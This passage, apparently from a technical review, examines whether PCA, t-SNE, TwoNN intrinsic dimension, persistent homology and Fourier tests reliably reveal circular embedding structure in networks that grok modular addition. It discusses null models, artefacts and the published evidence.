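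Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) worked out what happens when the weights just wander at random. Two positions on a random walk share all the steps up to the earlier one, so their dot product is proportional to the number of shared steps. For a long walk in many dimensions, the centred table of dot products has the waves cos(π*kt*/*T*) as its eigenvectors, where *T* is the length of the walk, and its eigenvalues are proportional to 1/*k*². The sum of 1/*k*² over all *k* is π²/6, so component *k* holds a share of

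6 / (π²*k*²)

The first two principal components of a random walk through thousands of dimensions hold 76% of its variance (61% and 15%), and the walk looks like a smooth arch when plotted on them. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also examined three real training runs, including one of a large image classifier, and found paths that resembled a random walk with a steady drift.

Xu found that weights follow an almost one-dimensional path during grokking. Xu trained two-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, saved the attention weights every 100 steps and applied PCA to their changes since the start. The first component held 68 to 83% of the variance in the runs that grokked. These figures look less striking next to the 61% that a random walk can produce, but Xu compared them with a random-walk null model and found them 5 to 20 standard deviations above it.

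A small difference can still be many standard deviations. In a matrix of 128 × 128 weights, the first component's share would vary by only about 0.3 percentage points from one ideal random walk to another, so an excess of two points would be highly significant. Xu does not explain how the null model generated its steps, but the excess over the ideal value is 7 to 22 points.

A steady drift could produce an excess of that size. For a random walk of 30 checkpoints, adding a constant drift a quarter as long as each random step raises the first component's share from 61% to about 79%. Weight decay is one possible source of drift, since it pulls all the weights towards zero. Xu's comparison therefore rules out a random walk without drift, but a null model with drift would better test whether the path has any structure specific to grokking. Runs without weight decay, most of which never generalised,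 also had moderately high shares.

### Could the addition circle be an artefact?

Phantom oscillations arise in PCA because the data are already smooth in time or space. The symbols in modular addition have no such order, so if neighbouring numbers end up with similar embeddings, training must have made them similar. Smoothness alone therefore can't explain the circle that Liu and colleagues found.

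Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), three of whom worked on the 2022 paper, discuss the objection in *From Neurons to Neutrons*. In phantom oscillations, they write, each component usually has a different frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. Trained addition networks don't show this preference for low frequencies. The lowest key frequency in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, for example, was 14.

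A network trained on addition modulo a prime *p*, starting with random vectors for all its symbols, should also be no more likely on average to learn one frequency than another. Multiplying every number in the addition table by 3 gives the same table under different names, since *a* + *b* = *c* implies 3*a* + 3*b* = 3*c*, and this renaming turns one frequency into another. The frequencies the network learns in a particular run must therefore depend on that run's initial weights and training data.

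Kitouni and colleagues mainly studied a harder case, networks that predict properties of atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons. Each number again has its own embedding, but the main target, binding energy, varies fairly smoothly with both. A network that learns this could acquire smooth embeddings, which PCA would turn into waves. The embeddings formed a helix in the first three components, and a few components preserved most of the network's accuracy.

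The accuracy result is weak evidence against an artefact, because slow waves summarise smooth data efficiently, so keeping them would preserve accuracy either way. The helical shape is more informative, because a helix needs two components with the same frequency, which the usual phantom pattern lacks. The proton embeddings also split into even and odd numbers, and smoothness cannot produce that alternation.

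### A fair test by shuffling labels

A viewer can still be too quick to accept a rough ring as a circle. With 53 numbers, a perfect circle can have any of 26 frequencies, each of which puts the numbers in a different order, so the viewer can try all 26 and report the best match.

With few numbers, such a match is quite likely by chance. Five points on a ring can have 12 different orders, ignoring rotations and reflections. Two of them have equal steps: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0, 2, 4, 1, 3. A random order therefore has equal steps one time in six. With seven numbers, the chance is one in 120.

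For larger *p*, a fair null model gives the shuffled data the same freedom as the viewer:

1. Write the plotted position of number *a* as a complex number *z*ₐ = *x*ₐ + i*y*ₐ.
2. For each frequency *k*, calculate the share of the plotted variance that fits a circle of that frequency, |Σₐ *z*ₐe^(−2πi*ka*/*p*)|² / (*p* Σₐ |*z*ₐ|²). Do the same for −*k*, because the plot may be mirrored.
3. Keep the highest share.
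4. Shuffle the labels, repeat steps 2 and 3, and do this thousands of times.
5. Count how often a shuffled plot does at least as well as the real one.

PCA doesn't use the labels, so there is no need to rerun it after each shuffle. If the two plotted components have similar variances, the probability that the best share exceeds *x* by chance is roughly 52(1 − *x*)⁵¹ for *p* = 53. The best share averages about 9% in shuffled plots and exceeds 15% in only one shuffle in a hundred. This one-in-a-hundred threshold would be 10% if the viewer had chosen one frequency in advance, and about 21% if the viewer had searched all 26 successive pairs of components as well as all the frequencies.

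A clean circle scores close to 100%, which is too high for the choice among orderings to explain. The test matters for ragged rings, especially those from early in training, where a viewer could easily imagine a faint order that isn't there.

The test measures only the order of the labels. A shapeless cloud of points can still score well above chance if the points' angles follow the numbers. Showing that the points form a ring requires a separate check, such as comparing their distances from the centre with those in a PCA plot of random vectors.

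### One circle, different algorithms

Even if a circle passes both tests, it doesn't show how the network adds. Zhong and colleagues found that some networks with circular embeddings use the "pizza" algorithm, which computes the answer from the midpoint of the two inputs' embeddings. Others use the "clock" algorithm described by Nanda and colleagues, which adds angles.

With *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, one frequency contributes the following scores for a possible answer *c*, up to a constant:

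- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in a pizza network comes from the midpoint's distance to the centre. Modulo 53, both 15 + 15 and 2 + 28 make 30. At frequency 1, the midpoint for 15 + 15 lies on the circle, but the midpoint for 2 + 28 is 3% of the radius from the centre, where all the slices meet. A pizza network therefore needs circles at other frequencies to answer 2 + 28 reliably. At frequency 2, for example, the midpoint for the same pair is 99.8% of the radius from the centre.

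Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. They measured how much the correct answer's score depends on *a* − *b*, which should matter for a pizza but not for a clock. They also compared how the scores respond to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The responses should be the same for both embeddings in a pizza, which uses only their sum, but can differ in a clock.

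Kitouni and colleagues describe a more visual check called latent space topography. They take a grid of points in the plane of the PCA plot, convert each point back into a full embedding and run the rest of the network on it. Colouring the plane by the network's output reveals a pattern like pizza slices, which a plot of the embeddings alone cannot show. They also confirm that fixed attention, which weights all positions equally, led to a qualitatively different solution from attention that depends on the input.

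McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that clock and pizza are versions of one abstract procedure rather than fundamentally different algorithms. In this procedure, each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and the network combines several frequencies to single out the right one. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. On this view, clock and pizza differ in how they handle each frequency. That difference still affects which sums are hard for a network, but the circle in the embeddings is the same in both cases.

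## When can a t-SNE plot be trusted?

t-SNE rearranges points on a flat map instead of projecting them onto a plane, so it can show structure that no pair of principal components would reveal. But the map can also contain clusters and rings that barely exist in the data, and it has two dimensions whether the embeddings vary in two directions or in 52.

### How t-SNE makes a map

For *n* points, the method of van der Maaten and Hinton works as follows:

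1. Turn distances into probabilities. If *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between points *i* and *j*, the probability that *i* would pick *j* as its neighbour is *p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²), where the sum runs over all points except *i*.
2. Set the bandwidth σᵢ, which controls how fast the probability falls with distance. The user chooses a "perplexity", and the program searches for the σᵢ at which 2^*H* has that value, where *H* is the entropy of the probabilities in bits. This is the formula for effective dimension, applied to neighbours instead of directions, so a perplexity of 30 means roughly 30 effective neighbours.
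3. Combine the two directions into one input affinity, *p*ᵢⱼ = (*p*(*j*|*i*) + *p*(*i*|*j*)) / 2*n*.
4. Place the points at random, very close to the centre of the map.
5. Calculate the map's own affinities. For two points a distance *D* apart on the map, *q*ᵢⱼ is 1/(1 + *D*²), divided by the sum of that expression over all pairs.
6. Move the points in small steps to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log(*p*ᵢⱼ/*q*ᵢⱼ), a measure of how badly the map's affinities match the input affinities.

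During the first steps, the program also multiplies every *p*ᵢⱼ by a constant, which is called early exaggeration. This pulls similar points into tight clumps that can still move past one another. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) gives a factor of 4 for the first 50 steps in the original method and 12 for the first 250 in a widely used later version.

The KL divergence penalises separating near neighbours much more than placing distant points together. A pair of near neighbours that the map places far apart, with *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.01, adds 0.23 to the total. A pair of distant points that the map places close together, with *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.1, subtracts 0.023, and the only penalty is that less affinity remains for other pairs. The map therefore tends to keep neighbours together, even if this puts distant points next to each other.

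The function in step 5 has a "heavy tail", meaning that it falls slowly with distance. It drops to a hundredth of its maximum at a distance of 9.9, whereas the function in an older version of the method, exp(−*D*²), does so at 2.1. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose the heavy tail because a plane has too little room. In ten dimensions, 11 points can be equally far from one another, but on a plane only three can. The heavy tail lets moderately distant points spread out, which also opens up the white space between clusters that makes t-SNE plots look clear.

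### What the proofs guarantee

Linderman and Steinerberger proved that early exaggeration makes each cluster shrink exponentially fast on the map, provided that the step sizes are suitable and any two points in the same cluster of *m* points have an affinity of at least 1/(10*nm*). Two clusters could still shrink onto the same spot, although this is extremely unlikely from a random start.

Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* that, with at least 99% probability, t-SNE gives each cluster its own separate place on the map if the clusters are round and well separated. This means that distances within a cluster are all similar and distances between clusters are somewhat larger. The theorem also requires the number of clusters to be far below *n*^(1/5), where *n* is the number of points. Since *n*^(1/5) is only 2.2 for 53 points and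 2.6 for 113, the theorem cannot be used for embedding matrices of those sizes.

Both theorems also show that clustered data produces a clustered map, but a researcher looking at a plot needs to infer from the map whether the data is clustered.

### The same map from very different data

In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2026) proved that this inference can fail. They measured clusters with the silhouette score, which is the average of (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*) over all points, where *a* is a point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 when the clusters are barely separate.

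The paper's 2025 preprint includes an example with 100 points in 100 dimensions. The t-SNE map shows two obvious clusters with a silhouette score of 0.918, but the same groups score 0.006 in the original data.

The cause is that adding a constant *C* to every squared distance does not change the probabilities in step 1. It multiplies each exponential by exp(−*C*/2σᵢ²), which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. For example, suppose a point has two neighbours at squared distances 1 and 2, and 2σᵢ² = 1. Step 1 assigns them probabilities of 73% and 27%. At squared distances of 101 and 102 the probabilities are the same, although the farther neighbour is now only 0.5% farther away than the nearer one, instead of 41%.

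One can therefore inflate all the distances in a dataset until the points are almost equidistant without changing the possible t-SNE maps. Bergam and colleagues did this to gene-activity measurements from 2,638 blood cells. The resulting "impostor" dataset had much weaker clusters, but its t-SNE map was practically indistinguishable from the original's.

The impostor dataset keeps the order of each point's neighbours from nearest to farthest, so the t-SNE plot still reflects which points are closer than others, but not how much closer they are.

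Because of this property, a t-SNE map of embeddings can't measure their effective dimension. Adding a constant to all the squared distances between 53 points adds the same variance to each of the 52 available directions. The embeddings with 36% of their variance in a circle and the rest spread evenly over the other 50 directions have an effective dimension of about 30, but their squared distances are those of a perfect circle plus a constant. t-SNE can therefore produce exactly the same maps for them as for a perfect circle, whose effective dimension is 2.

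The same property can be an advantage, because random noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE largely ignores that shared amount. Bergam and colleagues drew points from two clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the dimension rose, the distances became more uniform, but the t-SNE maps hardly changed. So a ring on a t-SNE map could be a real circle that accounts for only a small part of the variance.

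### Embeddings are nearly equidistant

A t-SNE plot becomes unreliable when the leftover differences in distance are noise. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points and produced strikingly different maps by carefully choosing changes of at most 1% to the squared distances. They also proved that any map t-SNE can converge to, for any dataset, is a possible map of some set of almost equidistant points.

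Random embeddings are close to this case. The squared distance between two random vectors in 256 dimensions is a sum of 256 independent terms, so it typically differs from its average by about √(2/256), or 9%. t-SNE amplifies this variation because it adjusts σᵢ to reach the chosen perplexity, however small the differences in distance are. With 53 random embeddings and a perplexity of 30, a pair whose squared distance is 9% below average gets roughly three times the typical affinity.

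Bergam and colleagues designed their changes to produce particular maps, so their result doesn't show that random embeddings will produce a convincing circle. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) plots 500 random points in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 30 they form an evenly spread cloud, but at a perplexity of 2 they form dramatic clumps.

Chance differences can also hide a faint circle. When a circle adds a variance of 10 to 256-dimensional noise of variance 1, PCA recovers it with a correlation of 0.93. In the same embeddings, noise contributes 512 to the average squared distance between two numbers, and the circle adds 80 if they are on opposite sides. A number's true neighbour on the circle is then farther away than the number opposite about one time in ten, and farther away than a number a quarter of the way round about one time in four. t-SNE gives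 the most weight to close pairs, so it would probably lose a faint circle before PCA does. Planting circles of known strength in random matrices would show how faint a circle t-SNE can still draw.

Some perfectly structured embeddings give t-SNE no information. In the ring that uses all 26 frequencies for 53 numbers, every pair of numbers is the same distance apart, so t-SNE's input affinities are all equal. In a trained network close to this ideal, small deviations from it would determine the whole map.

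### One extra point, or one distant point

A single added point can also hide real clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters clearly. After they added one "poison" point at the average position of the others, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot but were still visible in the PCA plot.

This happens because, in many dimensions, the squared distance from a random point to the centre is only about half of that between two random points. The added point becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point and takes up much of the affinity that held the clusters together. The same could happen in a transformer that has embeddings for "plus" or "equals" as well as for numbers. If training leaves the vector for one of these symbols much shorter than the rest, it may lie near the centre,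 so it is safer to plot the numbers alone.

By contrast, t-SNE tends to hide outliers. Step 3 gives each point a total affinity of at least 1/(2*n*), however remote it is, so t-SNE has to place it near other points. Bergam and colleagues proved that for large datasets, no finished map can separate one point from the rest by more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest. In practice, the gap seldom exceeded 0.2 times that width. When they plotted 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the others, while PCA kept most of them apart. A t-SNE plot is therefore a poor way to check whether every number has joined a circle, since it may place one that hasn't among the others.

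### Perplexity with only 53 to 113 points

Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical perplexities, and the usual default is 30. These values have a very different effect on 53 embeddings than on thousands of points. The last column of the table is for 53 numbers on a perfect circle and compares the probability that a number picks an adjacent number with the probability that it picks one on the opposite side:

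| Perplexity | Share of the other 52 numbers | Share of the other 112 numbers | Adjacent versus opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 4% | more than 10³⁰ to 1 |
| 15 | 29% | 13% | about 50,000 to 1 |
| 30 | 58% | 27% | 46 to 1 |
| 50 | 96% | 45% | 2.2 to 1 |

At a perplexity of 50, nearly all the other numbers count as neighbours, so little contrast remains between near and distant ones. The maximum perplexity is 52, which would make all of them equally likely neighbours. Wattenberg and colleagues found that implementations can behave unexpectedly when the perplexity exceeds the number of points. A very low perplexity is also a problem, because the map then depends on which few numbers happen to be closest.

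Other fields' rules for choosing perplexity don't transfer well. *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (Kobak and Berens, 2019) recommends about 1% of the sample size for large collections of cells, which for 53 embeddings would be about half a neighbour. Arora and colleagues suggest roughly the expected cluster size, but a circle has no clusters. Each run takes little time with so few points, so a researcher can show maps for several perplexities and random starts instead of choosing one.

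### Missed clusters and broken circles

t-SNE can miss clusters even without a poison point. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, found five datasets with clear clusters in their input affinities that t-SNE drew as a diamond full of tiny groups, a ball or a tangle. On the three smallest, perplexities from 10 to 150 did not help. Better optimisation methods reached a lower KL divergence without revealing the clusters, while a rival method showed them clearly on maps with a higher KL divergence. Yang and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in what t-SNE minimises.

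They also checked the two theorems' conditions on real data, including standard t-SNE examples, and found violations in every dataset. In a synthetic dataset of two crescents, 92% of the pairs within a cluster had too little affinity to meet the conditions of Linderman and Steinerberger's theorem.

These failures are less worrying for embeddings than they may seem. The five datasets had between 58,000 and 11 million points, so a perplexity of 150 covered at most 0.3% of them. Distant members of the same cluster had almost no affinity for each other, so nothing held the cluster together. But with 53 points and a perplexity of 30, each point has a substantial affinity for more than half of the others.

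A circle poses a different problem because it is continuous. *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding under f-divergences* (Im, Verma and Branson, 2018) compared the KL divergence with four other ways of measuring the mismatch between *p* and *q*. The KL divergence did best on data with clusters. On continuous data, such as images of a gradually turning face, it did worse than the reverse KL divergence, which swaps *p* and *q*. Using it also split a rolled-up sheet, the "Swiss roll", into separate pieces.

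Some of these failures come from the starting positions rather than from the KL divergence, which Im and colleagues blame. Linderman and Steinerberger found that t-SNE tangles even a straight line in three dimensions when the points start at random positions. Parts of the line cross early on and then block each other, because only near neighbours pull strongly on each point. With much stronger early exaggeration and a smaller step size, the points lined up correctly.

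Kobak and Linderman (2021) ran the most relevant test in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*. They ran t-SNE with its default settings on 7,000 points from a circle with very little noise. The map was a knot when the starting positions were random, but a circle when they were the points' first two principal components. UMAP, a newer method that also pulls near neighbours together, turned the same circle into a tangled web with several tears from a random start. Bergam and colleagues found UMAP just as unstable as t-SNE on nearly equidistant points.

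With 53 numbers, a knot is less likely, again because each number has a noticeable affinity for much of the circle. But in this experiment PCA had already recovered the circle, and t-SNE merely preserved it. If a researcher starts t-SNE from PCA and both plots show a circle, the second plot does not independently confirm the first. Kobak and Berens address a related worry, that starting from PCA could impose false structure. They point out that random starts also impose an arbitrary layout, which changes from run to run. For embeddings, the most informative result would be the same ring from many random starts.

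A ring that appears in repeated t-SNE runs could still be false. Wattenberg and colleagues plotted two groups of 75 random points in 50 dimensions with the same centre, one group 50 times more tightly packed than the other. At a perplexity of 50, the outer group formed a circle around the inner one, although its points had no circular order. The circle was absent at a perplexity of 30. Comparing the map with shuffled labels, as for a PCA plot, would expose the false circle, because the real labels around it would also be in random order. A researcher who searched several perplexities and starts for the best ring would need to repeat the search with the shuffled labels. Researchers can also use persistent homology to look for a loop in the original distances, without making a map.

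### What the published plots show

The best-known t-SNE plots in this field, by Power and colleagues, show the rows of the output layer, which are the weights that turn the network's final activations into a score for each possible answer. They don't show the input embeddings, which have one vector per symbol. The output weights can have a clear structure even if the input embeddings have less structure or a different one.

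One plot comes from a network that learned to compose the 120 permutations of five objects, the group S₅. The permutations form clusters, each a coset of a particular subgroup or a closely related one. The subgroup's ten permutations combine like the symmetries of a regular pentagon. Composing all ten with one fixed permutation gives a coset, so 12 cosets are enough to cover all 120.

t-SNE can exaggerate clusters, but it doesn't use the labels, so it is very unlikely to have grouped the permutations into cosets by accident. There are about 10¹⁴ ways to choose ten permutations out of 120, and only 72 of them give cosets of this kind, so a random set of ten would be a coset about once in 1.6 trillion attempts. The plot is therefore strong evidence that the output weights reflect the structure of the group. It is not evidence of a low linear dimension, because the centres of 12 clusters can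 spread over 11 directions.

The other plot comes from modular addition. Power and colleagues joined each number to the number 8 larger, and the lines formed a "number line" that reflects the circular structure of the task. With their modulus of 97, a circle of frequency 12 would explain this pattern. Adding 1 would move a number 12/97 of a turn around the circle, so adding 8 would move it 96/97 of a turn, to the position next to where it started.

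A t-SNE map is harder to read when a network uses several circles of similar size. Nanda and colleagues' transformer has the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If each frequency has a circle of the same radius *R*, the average squared distance between two numbers is 10.1*R*². Consecutive numbers are farther apart than average, at 13.9*R*², while numbers that differ by 16, 22 or 33 are the closest, at 4.8*R*², 5.2*R*² and 5.4*R*². The nearest neighbours of 0 are therefore 16, 97, 22, 91, 33 and 80, and a good map would place 1 far from 0.

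No simple ring can keep all these neighbours together. For example, on a ring that goes up in steps of 16, two numbers that differ by 22 are 41 places apart. A t-SNE map of these embeddings could therefore look disorderly even though the embeddings consist entirely of circles. A viewer who only checks whether 1 is next to 2 would miss the structure.

Power and colleagues found clear structure "for some networks", and it was more apparent with weight decay. They don't report what share of networks had this structure, or the perplexity and starting positions they used. Networks with one dominant circle may give clearer maps than networks with several. The published plots also come only from networks that had already generalised, so they can't show whether the structure appeared when the networks began to generalise.

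The unpublished t-SNE plots of Liu and colleagues cover the relevant period, memorisation, and showed no structure. But a plot could also show no structure because a circle is faint, because there are several circles of similar size, or because the perplexity is unsuitable. One could narrow this down by adding an artificial circle to the embeddings of a memorising network and gradually strengthening it until it appears in the t-SNE plot. A plot with no structure would then rule out a single circle above that strength, at least for the same perplexity and starting positions.

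## Which tests are stronger than a picture?

With a PCA or t-SNE plot, the viewer judges by eye whether the points form a circle. Researchers can instead analyse the distances between neighbouring points, test whether the points surround a hole, or test whether the embeddings consist of a few waves. Each of these tests can give good evidence of structure, but to find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the network's vectors and measure its accuracy again.

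### Intrinsic dimension from two neighbours

TwoNN estimates intrinsic dimension from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), who introduced it in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, start from how fast space fills up. Going twice as far from a point takes in twice as many others on a line, four times as many on a surface and 2^*d* times as many in *d* dimensions. In high dimensions, the second neighbour is therefore usually only slightly farther away than the first. If μ is the second distance divided by the first, and the points near each other are scattered evenly at random, the share of points with a ratio of at most μ is

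*F*(μ) = 1 − μ^(−*d*)

Half of the ratios should then exceed 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface and 1.035 in 20 dimensions. The estimate takes three steps:

1. Calculate μ for every point.
2. Sort the ratios to get *F*(μ), the share of points with a ratio no larger than μ.
3. Plot −log(1 − *F*(μ)) against log μ and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is *d*.

Maximising the likelihood of the ratios gives a simpler formula, *d* = *n* / Σ log μᵢ. For example, four points with ratios of 1.1, 1.3, 1.5 and 2 give 4/1.46, or about 2.7 dimensions.

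Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 2.01 for 2,500 points from a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions. However, a few extreme ratios can ruin the fit. For a 20-dimensional dataset with many outliers, the estimate was 6.05, but it rose to 22.16 when they left out the 10% of points with the largest ratios, which they recommend always doing.

Noise makes the estimate depend on scale. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points on a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With random subsets of around 1,000 points, the estimate was 2. With more points, the nearest neighbours were so close together that noise contributed much of the distance between them, and the estimate rose. They therefore suggest repeating the calculation on subsets of different sizes and looking for a range where the estimate stays constant. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension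 Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to more distant neighbours, which makes it less sensitive to noise.

Sparse sampling is harder to fix. TwoNN is fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions but underestimates higher ones. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that this error grows drastically with the true dimension.

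A more basic problem for embeddings is that TwoNN fails on a perfect circle. If 53 numbers are evenly spaced around it, each has two nearest neighbours at the same distance, so the ratio of those distances, μ, is always 1. Log μ is then 0 and the estimate is infinite. The same is true of any combination of perfect circles, since the numbers *a* + *m* and *a* − *m* are always equally far from *a*. Small irregularities don't help much. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, gives a version of the formula for a single ratio, log 2 / log μ. If one neighbour is 1% farther away than the other, the estimate is about 70, although 53 points can't span more than 52 dimensions.

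### How far PCA and TwoNN can disagree

TwoNN is more useful on hidden activations, where there are many more points. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) compared it with PCA in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, PCA needed about 200 components to reach 90% of the variance, but TwoNN gave a dimension of about 18. In the networks they studied, the PCA count was generally 10 to 100 times the TwoNN estimate.

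Such a gap could also arise without curvature, because a 90% count includes many directions that each hold little variance. Ansuini and colleagues tested this by generating a Gaussian cloud with the same variances and correlations as the activations. TwoNN gave a far higher dimension for the cloud than for the activations, and the estimate kept growing as they added points. The low value for the real activations must therefore depend on something that variances and correlations don't capture, such as curvature.

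The PCA count followed much the same pattern from layer to layer in a trained VGG-16 as in one with random weights, but the TwoNN estimates followed very different patterns in the two networks. Across 14 trained classifiers, those with a lower TwoNN dimension in the last hidden layer tended to make fewer errors on test images (the correlation between dimension and error was 0.94).

Schulte and Rügamer argue that these estimates don't measure intrinsic dimension. They prove that a layer can't increase the intrinsic dimension of its input if it can't stretch distances by more than a fixed factor, which is true of most kinds of layer. Yet TwoNN estimates usually rise over the first layers of a network. In their tests on language models, the estimates rose and fell with the entropy of the variances, so TwoNN may be less independent of the spectral measures than it seems.

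Their argument applies especially to modular addition, because the network has a finite number of possible inputs. Its activations are therefore a finite set of points, whose intrinsic dimension is zero throughout training. A change in the TwoNN estimate reflects a real change in how the points are spaced, but not literally a change in the number of coordinates needed to describe them.

### Local dimension during grokking

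In *Less is More*, Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025) trained small two-layer transformers on between 10% and 50% of the addition table modulo 197. They took up to 3,000 activation vectors from the last layer, all from training examples, and removed duplicates. They then applied TwoNN to the 64 nearest neighbours of each vector and averaged the results.

This local dimension rose during the first few thousand steps in every setting. It then dropped in the networks that went on to generalise, at about the time their test accuracy began to climb. It stayed mostly flat in the networks trained on 10% or 15% of the table, which did not generalise within 60,000 steps. The local dimension therefore distinguished the two groups without test data, even though training accuracy was almost perfect in both.

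Ruppik and colleagues stress that only relative changes in the dimension estimate are meaningful, because its absolute value depends on the sample and the neighbourhood size. When they added noise with a standard deviation of just 0.01 per coordinate to a language model's activations, the estimate shifted by more than one dimension. A fall in the estimate during grokking could therefore mean that the activations became less noisy around a shape that already existed.

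### Looking for a loop

Persistent homology is a method for finding holes in a set of points. The usual version for loops works as follows:

1. Choose a distance ε, starting at zero, and gradually increase it.
2. Join any two points that are at most ε apart, and fill in a triangle as soon as all three of its sides are present.
3. Record the ε at which each loop appears (its birth) and the ε at which triangles have filled it in (its death).
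4. Subtract birth from death to get the loop's persistence. Loops with high persistence suggest a real hole, and short-lived ones are usually noise.

For four evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, the loop appears at a distance of 1.41, the side of the square, and disappears at 2, when the diagonals complete the triangles. Its persistence is 0.59. With 53 points, the loop lasts from 0.12 to 1.75, a persistence of 1.63. Persistence doesn't depend on the labels, so a circle with its numbers in scrambled order gets the same value.

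Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) applied this method to grokking in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*. They trained two-layer transformers and MLPs on addition modulo 113, 149 and 197, with 20 to 30% of the table and five random seeds per setting. They looked for loops in the embedding matrix but measured local dimension, with TwoNN, on the transformer's second-layer activations. For the transformers that added modulo 197, they found:

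| Measure | Measured on | While memorising | After generalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest persistence of any loop | Embeddings | 0.075–0.08 | 0.20–0.25 |
| Total persistence of all loops | Embeddings | about 20 | 30–50 |
| Local dimension | Activations | 20–25 | about 5 |

In the MLPs, the highest persistence in the embeddings rose more than in the transformers, from about 0.08 to between 0.29 and 0.35. Test accuracy and the loops changed at about the same time in the MLPs, whereas in the transformers test accuracy changed about 1,000 steps earlier. Tang and colleagues saved the networks every 500 steps, so that lag is only two checkpoints long.

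A persistence of 0.25 is probably far below that of a single clean circle. Tang and colleagues centred and normalised the points first. If this gave the embeddings a typical length of 1, a perfect circle of 197 numbers would have a persistence of 1.70. Noise would lower the score, but so would having several circles. For example, if the modulo-113 transformer of Nanda and colleagues had equal circles at its five key frequencies and embeddings of length 1, the closest numbers would be 0.98 apart and an average pair about 1.42 apart. No loop could appear before 0.98, and triangles would probably have filled them all in by 1.42, so the persistence would be at most about 0.4. A perfectly structured network can therefore have a low score. In the extreme case of equal circles at every frequency, all the points are equally far apart, so every triangle appears at once and no loop forms.

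### What happened with permuted labels

Tang and colleagues randomly permuted some of the training labels to check that the loops were not just a result of long training. Transformers still grokked with up to 10% of the labels permuted. With 20% or more, they fitted the training data but did not generalise within 60,000 steps.

The change in the embeddings weakened as well. With up to 10% permuted labels, the highest loop persistence rose along with test accuracy (rank correlations between 0.69 and 0.80). At 20%, the correlation was only 0.08. These correlations are weak evidence that memorisation alone doesn't produce the loop, because two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if they are unrelated, and test accuracy can't correlate strongly with anything if it hardly moves. The persistence curves are more informative. They show the rise in persistence shrinking as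 the share of permuted labels grows.

The MLP results were less clear. In the embeddings, the correlation was inconsistent even with correct labels, averaging 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.41. In the third hidden layer, it was 0.76 with correct labels and 0.56 with half of them permuted, and it disappeared only when all the labels were permuted. Tang and colleagues suggest that the MLPs were partway towards generalising at intermediate levels of permutation. For the MLPs, then, the control supports a link between generalisation and loops more strongly in the deeper layers than in the embeddings.

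### Loops that disappear in noise

Persistent homology can miss a loop that a plot shows. In *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) placed points on a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every coordinate. The circle accounted for about a quarter of the variance, and t-SNE and UMAP plots showed it clearly. But persistent homology could fail to distinguish its loop from the many small loops caused by noise.

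Noise adds about 2 × 50 × 0.25² = 6.25 to every squared distance, while the circle adds at most 4. All the distances become similar, so the real loop appears late and persists only briefly. *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (2024) studies this problem for data with many more coordinates than points. A matrix of 53 embeddings in 256 dimensions is such a case.

Damrich and colleagues recommend a different measure of distance. They link each point to its nearest neighbours and count two points as close if a random walk along the links easily gets from one to the other. This measure recovered the circle. With embeddings, however, a number's nearest neighbours may be due to chance, so it would be worth running the same procedure on random matrices.

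### Testing for waves

A Fourier test checks directly whether the embeddings consist of a few waves. It uses the same transform as Nanda and colleagues and measures how much of the variance each frequency accounts for. In a random matrix of 53 embeddings in 256 dimensions, each of the 26 frequencies accounts for about 3.8% of the variance, and the five strongest together account for about 21%. A network whose five strongest frequencies account for 90% is clearly different from a random matrix.

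The Fourier test can find much fainter circles than PCA can. For a matrix of this size, the faintest circle PCA can detect accounts for about 1.7% of the variance. In the Fourier test, a circle of that strength would make its frequency about seven standard deviations stronger than chance. The test is more sensitive because the researcher specifies the waves in advance, whereas PCA has to estimate the circle's directions from noisy data. A Fourier test is therefore a better way to look for early structure in a network that is still memorising.

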